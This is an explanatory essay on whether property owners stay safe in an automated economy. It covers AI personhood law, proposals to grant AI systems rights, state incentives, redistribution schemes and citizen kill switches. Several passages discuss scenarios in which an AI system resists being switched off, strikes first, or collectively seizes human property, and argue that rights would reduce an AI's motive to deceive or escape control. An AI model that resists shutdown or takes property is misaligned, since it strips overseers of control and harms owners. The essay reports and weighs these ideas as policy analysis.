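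A reply to *On owning galaxies* argues that the survival of property rights is one possibility among many. It suggests that future AI systems may be aligned as current ones are, following their developer's written specification as the developer intended. If a specification told a system to deal fairly with people, such a system wouldn't look for loopholes. Owners would then depend on whoever wrote the specification and whoever could change it.

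### The current law on AI personhood

The law in most countries treats an AI system as property, so it can't own anything itself. In the United States, Idaho explicitly ruled out personhood for AI systems in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also forbid AI systems to own property or serve as company officers. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one.

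These rules protect human owners from rival claims, but they can also work against those owners in an automated economy. In 2022, an American appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law. The medicine company has no human researchers. If its AI systems invented a drug without any human contribution, it might be unable to get an American patent. Other firms could then copy the drug, and the company's shareholders would lose a valuable piece of property.

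Banning AI systems from owning property also separates them clearly from people, which makes it easier for them to take people's property collectively. AI systems that own nothing also have no property of their own to lose by taking someone else's.

### Whether AI systems should have property rights

Denying AI systems property rights benefits their owners, because the owners keep whatever a system earns beyond its running costs. If the system owned itself, it could save that money and gradually come to own more than the people it works for.

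The case for granting AI systems rights is that systems without rights have little to lose from rebellion. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the incentives of a company whose AI system is partly misaligned. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company will want to switch the current system off. A capable system would foresee this and resist, so each side has a reason to strike first.

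Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The invented payoffs below show how trade could change each side's choice.

| What one side does | Its payoff if the other side keeps the peace | Its payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace, without trade | 50 | 0 |
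| Keeps the peace and trades | 150 | 0 |
| Attacks | 80 | 20 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. With trade, keeping the peace is better if the other side has more than about a 22 percent chance of doing the same. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but two sides that deeply distrust each other could still fight.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make and enforce contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They prefer this to simpler remedies. Threatening to punish an AI system does little good if it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down isn't credible, because people could break it later, and such a promise helps the system only by making people worse off. A contract can help both sides. People might offer computing power that the AI system could use for its own goals in return for a cure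 for cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no victim would be left to sue after a breach, but billions of small deals could make peace more valuable than war.

Salib went further in AXRP's episode 44 (2025), saying that treating AI systems as property probably makes a catastrophe more likely. Barnett (2024) similarly argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI system that could pursue its goals openly within the law would have less reason to deceive people or escape their control.

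Trade protects owners only while they have something to sell. If trade with people were worth 10 to an AI system instead of 100, the system would get 60 from peace and 80 from attacking. With these payoffs, trade has to be worth more than 30 to prevent the attack. Salib and Goldstein think people may have useful work to offer for longer than many expect, even after AI systems become better at everything. But a shareholder who doesn't work can offer only the use of her property, which an attacker could take by force.

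Guive argues that AI systems would respect the property of people with nothing to sell, because this would protect the AI systems' own savings. He adds that if AI systems could demand wages, a developer could recover its costs only by training systems that wanted to pay it back, so it would have a commercial reason to solve alignment. His proposal would still be expensive for some owners, because people could keep their land, chip factories and other companies, but nobody would own the AI systems, just as nobody now owns slaves.

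Giving up part of the future surplus in exchange for safety could be reasonable for an owner who wants a comfortable life, but it would help rivals overtake an owner who wants to keep her share of the world's wealth. Granting AI systems rights also works much better before they could win a fight against people, because afterwards they would no longer need people's permission to own things.

### Governments that no longer need workers

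Governments have threatened property more often than machines have. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that states serve their people partly because they need workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund the government and soldiers to defend the country. This has given states reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

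AI could remove each of these reasons. If machines produce most of the income, the state can live on taxes from AI-run firms instead of depending on citizens' earnings. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders out of sympathy, and surveillance could help the state stop protests before they began. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to understand. People might still vote, but a government that ignored the result would have much less to fear. Competition between countries would push each of them to automate anyway.

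Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the idea that governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue tend to neglect their people. Drago and Laine think AI could likewise remove the incentive for governments and companies to invest in ordinary people.

These arguments are mostly about workers, but owners could be vulnerable too. Although their firms would pay the taxes, the state would need only the firms' profits, not the shareholders. Unlike an entrepreneur, the owner of an AI-run firm would take no knowledge with her if the government drove her out.

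Suppose a government values money 8 percent less for each year it has to wait, and the medicine company makes $40 million a year. If the government seizes the company and frightens off investors, so that profit stops growing, the profits it gains are worth $40 million/0.08, or $500 million. If it instead takes a 25 percent tax, which starts at $10 million a year, and profit grows by 7 percent a year, the tax is worth $10 million/(0.08 − 0.07), or $1 billion. The government then does better by leaving the company with its owners and taxing it. But if profit would grow by only 5 percent a year, the tax is worth about $333 million, and seizing the company is worth more. And if AI managers would keep profit growing by 7 percent whoever owned the company, seizing it is worth $4 billion.

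The government has a reason to respect private owners' property because it needs them to keep investing. That reason would weaken after breakaway, when income from machines can fund their expansion and new human savings no longer matter. Constitutions, courts and voters could still stop the government from seizing property, but it would have a stronger motive to get around them.

In response to the argument about the state, Davidson says that power would pass to a few people rather than leave human hands. A president with an automated army still decides what it does, if the army is aligned with him. This would somewhat reassure a person who cares only about whether humans stay in charge, but it would reassure a small shareholder much less, because the few people in power might take her shares.

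### Evidence from oil states and pensions

Oil states show what can happen when a government doesn't depend on its people for income. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil may therefore matter less than the institutions a country had when it found the oil.

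Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saved much of the income in a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Equatorial Guinea had been a dictatorship for decades when oil money began to arrive in the 1990s. The same president is still in power, and most of the population is still poor.

The treatment of property owners is more relevant to the shareholder. Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait depended on money from its merchant families, who used that dependence to demand a say in government and won an elected assembly in 1938. The political scientist Jill Crystal describes how oil income freed the rulers from needing the merchants' money. The merchants largely withdrew from politics, and in return the rulers let them grow rich through contracts and protected markets. They kept their absolute wealth but lost much of their control, as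 the constitutional monarchs did.

In 2017, the Saudi government detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, in what it called a campaign against corruption. It said it had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements. Whether or not the charges were true, very rich people gave up assets without an ordinary trial because they had no independent court to turn to.

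The danger to property owners may be greater than the example of oil states suggests, because rulers there still need human soldiers, officials and engineers. But many of the countries likely to lead in AI have older and stronger courts than most oil states had when they became rich.

Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that fears about the state may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. Public pensions alone cost about 8 percent of output on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

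Pensions are good evidence that a society can go on supporting people who don't work for a long time, but pensioners have advantages that future owners may lack. They vote in large numbers, their children work and pay taxes, and nearly every worker expects to be old one day. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that the safety of the elderly may owe as much to kindness as to law. Payments to people too disabled ever to work are a better test, since most taxpayers don't expect to need them. Many countries still make these payments, though they are often small, and, like pensions, they come from governments that answer to human voters.

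### Why owners need to worry about people without capital

The poorer half of American households own only about 1 percent of household-held public stock, so full automation would leave many people with very little income unless somebody supported them. They would have good reason to vote for taxes on capital. If they couldn't get those taxes by voting, some might support a government that promised to seize everything.

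Most owners could gain from taxes on wealth if the revenue were shared equally. The average American household had about $1.06 million in wealth in 2022, but the median household had only about $193,000, because a few large fortunes pull up the average. Suppose the government took 2 percent of every household's wealth each year and divided the money equally among all households. If nobody changed their behaviour, the median household would pay about $3,900 and receive about $21,200. An owner with a modest retirement account would therefore gain from the tax, as would a person who owns nothing, while a billionaire would lose.

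Even a rich owner might prefer a tax to the risk of losing everything. Suppose that without redistribution she has a 2 percent chance each year of having her property seized. She would then have a 36 percent chance of keeping it for 50 years. If a yearly tax of 1 percent of her wealth cut the risk to half a percent, her chance would rise to 78 percent, although the tax would leave her with about 39 percent less. On average, she would still end up with more by paying the tax, and the added safety is worth even more to an owner who mainly wants to be comfortable.

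The risk of losing their property in a revolt gives owners a reason to share their wealth. That reason weakens as AI takes over policing and makes revolts less likely to succeed. People without capital would therefore do better to secure their income while owners and governments still need their cooperation.

### From charity to kill switches

Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for supporting everyone by how much control each gives people over capital. That control affects what people could do if those in power stopped wanting to support them.

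| Proposal | Who holds the capital | What citizens could do if support were under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Appeal to the owners |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Vote for a government that will keep paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Vote for a government that will also use its power as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens | Vote their own shares and keep collecting dividends |
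| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, with physical control of machines | Switch the machines off |

Philanthropy could in principle last forever if each robot owner made a yearly gift to everyone else, knowing that the other owners would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. Trammell and Ho observe that taxes work similarly, since taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. But a shock or a new agreement among the rich could end the gifts, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts.

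A universal basic income, in which the government sends everyone cash, also depends on a government that can still tax firms, which might move abroad. A sovereign wealth fund would keep receiving dividends wherever the firms went, but politicians could still divert the money. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When oil income fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment roughly in half, to $1,022. The fund survived, but the state's supreme court upheld the cut, so residents couldn't make the state pay them the rest, even though they owned the fund on paper.

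A state fund can grow large while private owners still get richer. Suppose all capital earns 10 percent a year, and the state taxes private owners' profits at 20 percent and puts the money into a fund. The owners reinvest what they have left, and the fund reinvests everything. Private capital then grows by 8 percent a year and total capital by 10 percent. After about 38 years the fund owns half of all capital, and private owners have almost 19 times what they started with, compared with about 37 times without the tax. The fund could then pay half of all profits to citizens.

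The fund's holdings would also matter. If Growiec and colleagues are right that physical capital eventually earns nearly all income, a fund that held only rights to AI software could miss most of that income, and so could a tax on software.

Kulveit and his co-authors object that redistribution through the state can make people more dependent on it just as it stops needing them. A government that owns half of all capital could threaten to withhold the income of anyone who opposed it. Universal basic capital avoids some of this dependence by giving people assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund.

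Shareholders can sell their shares, however. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and company insiders and investment funds ended up with much of the stock. If 3 percent of the remaining holders sold their stakes each year and never bought new ones, only 22 percent of the original holders would still have theirs after 50 years. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their stakes to pay for an operation.

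The government could instead give people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons it might not. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones, so each person's shares would benefit other people too. And a large public fund might be able to buy private investments that aren't open to small savers.

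A kill switch would let citizens shut down or destroy machines they owned, as workers can stop production by going on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that, done badly, it would be extremely dangerous. One angry person with a switch on a power station could cut off a hospital's electricity. A switch on a single delivery robot would be much safer, but its owner would have little bargaining power unless thousands of others switched off theirs at the same time. The threat would also fail if an AI-run factory could replace the robots within a day or disable the switches before anyone used them.
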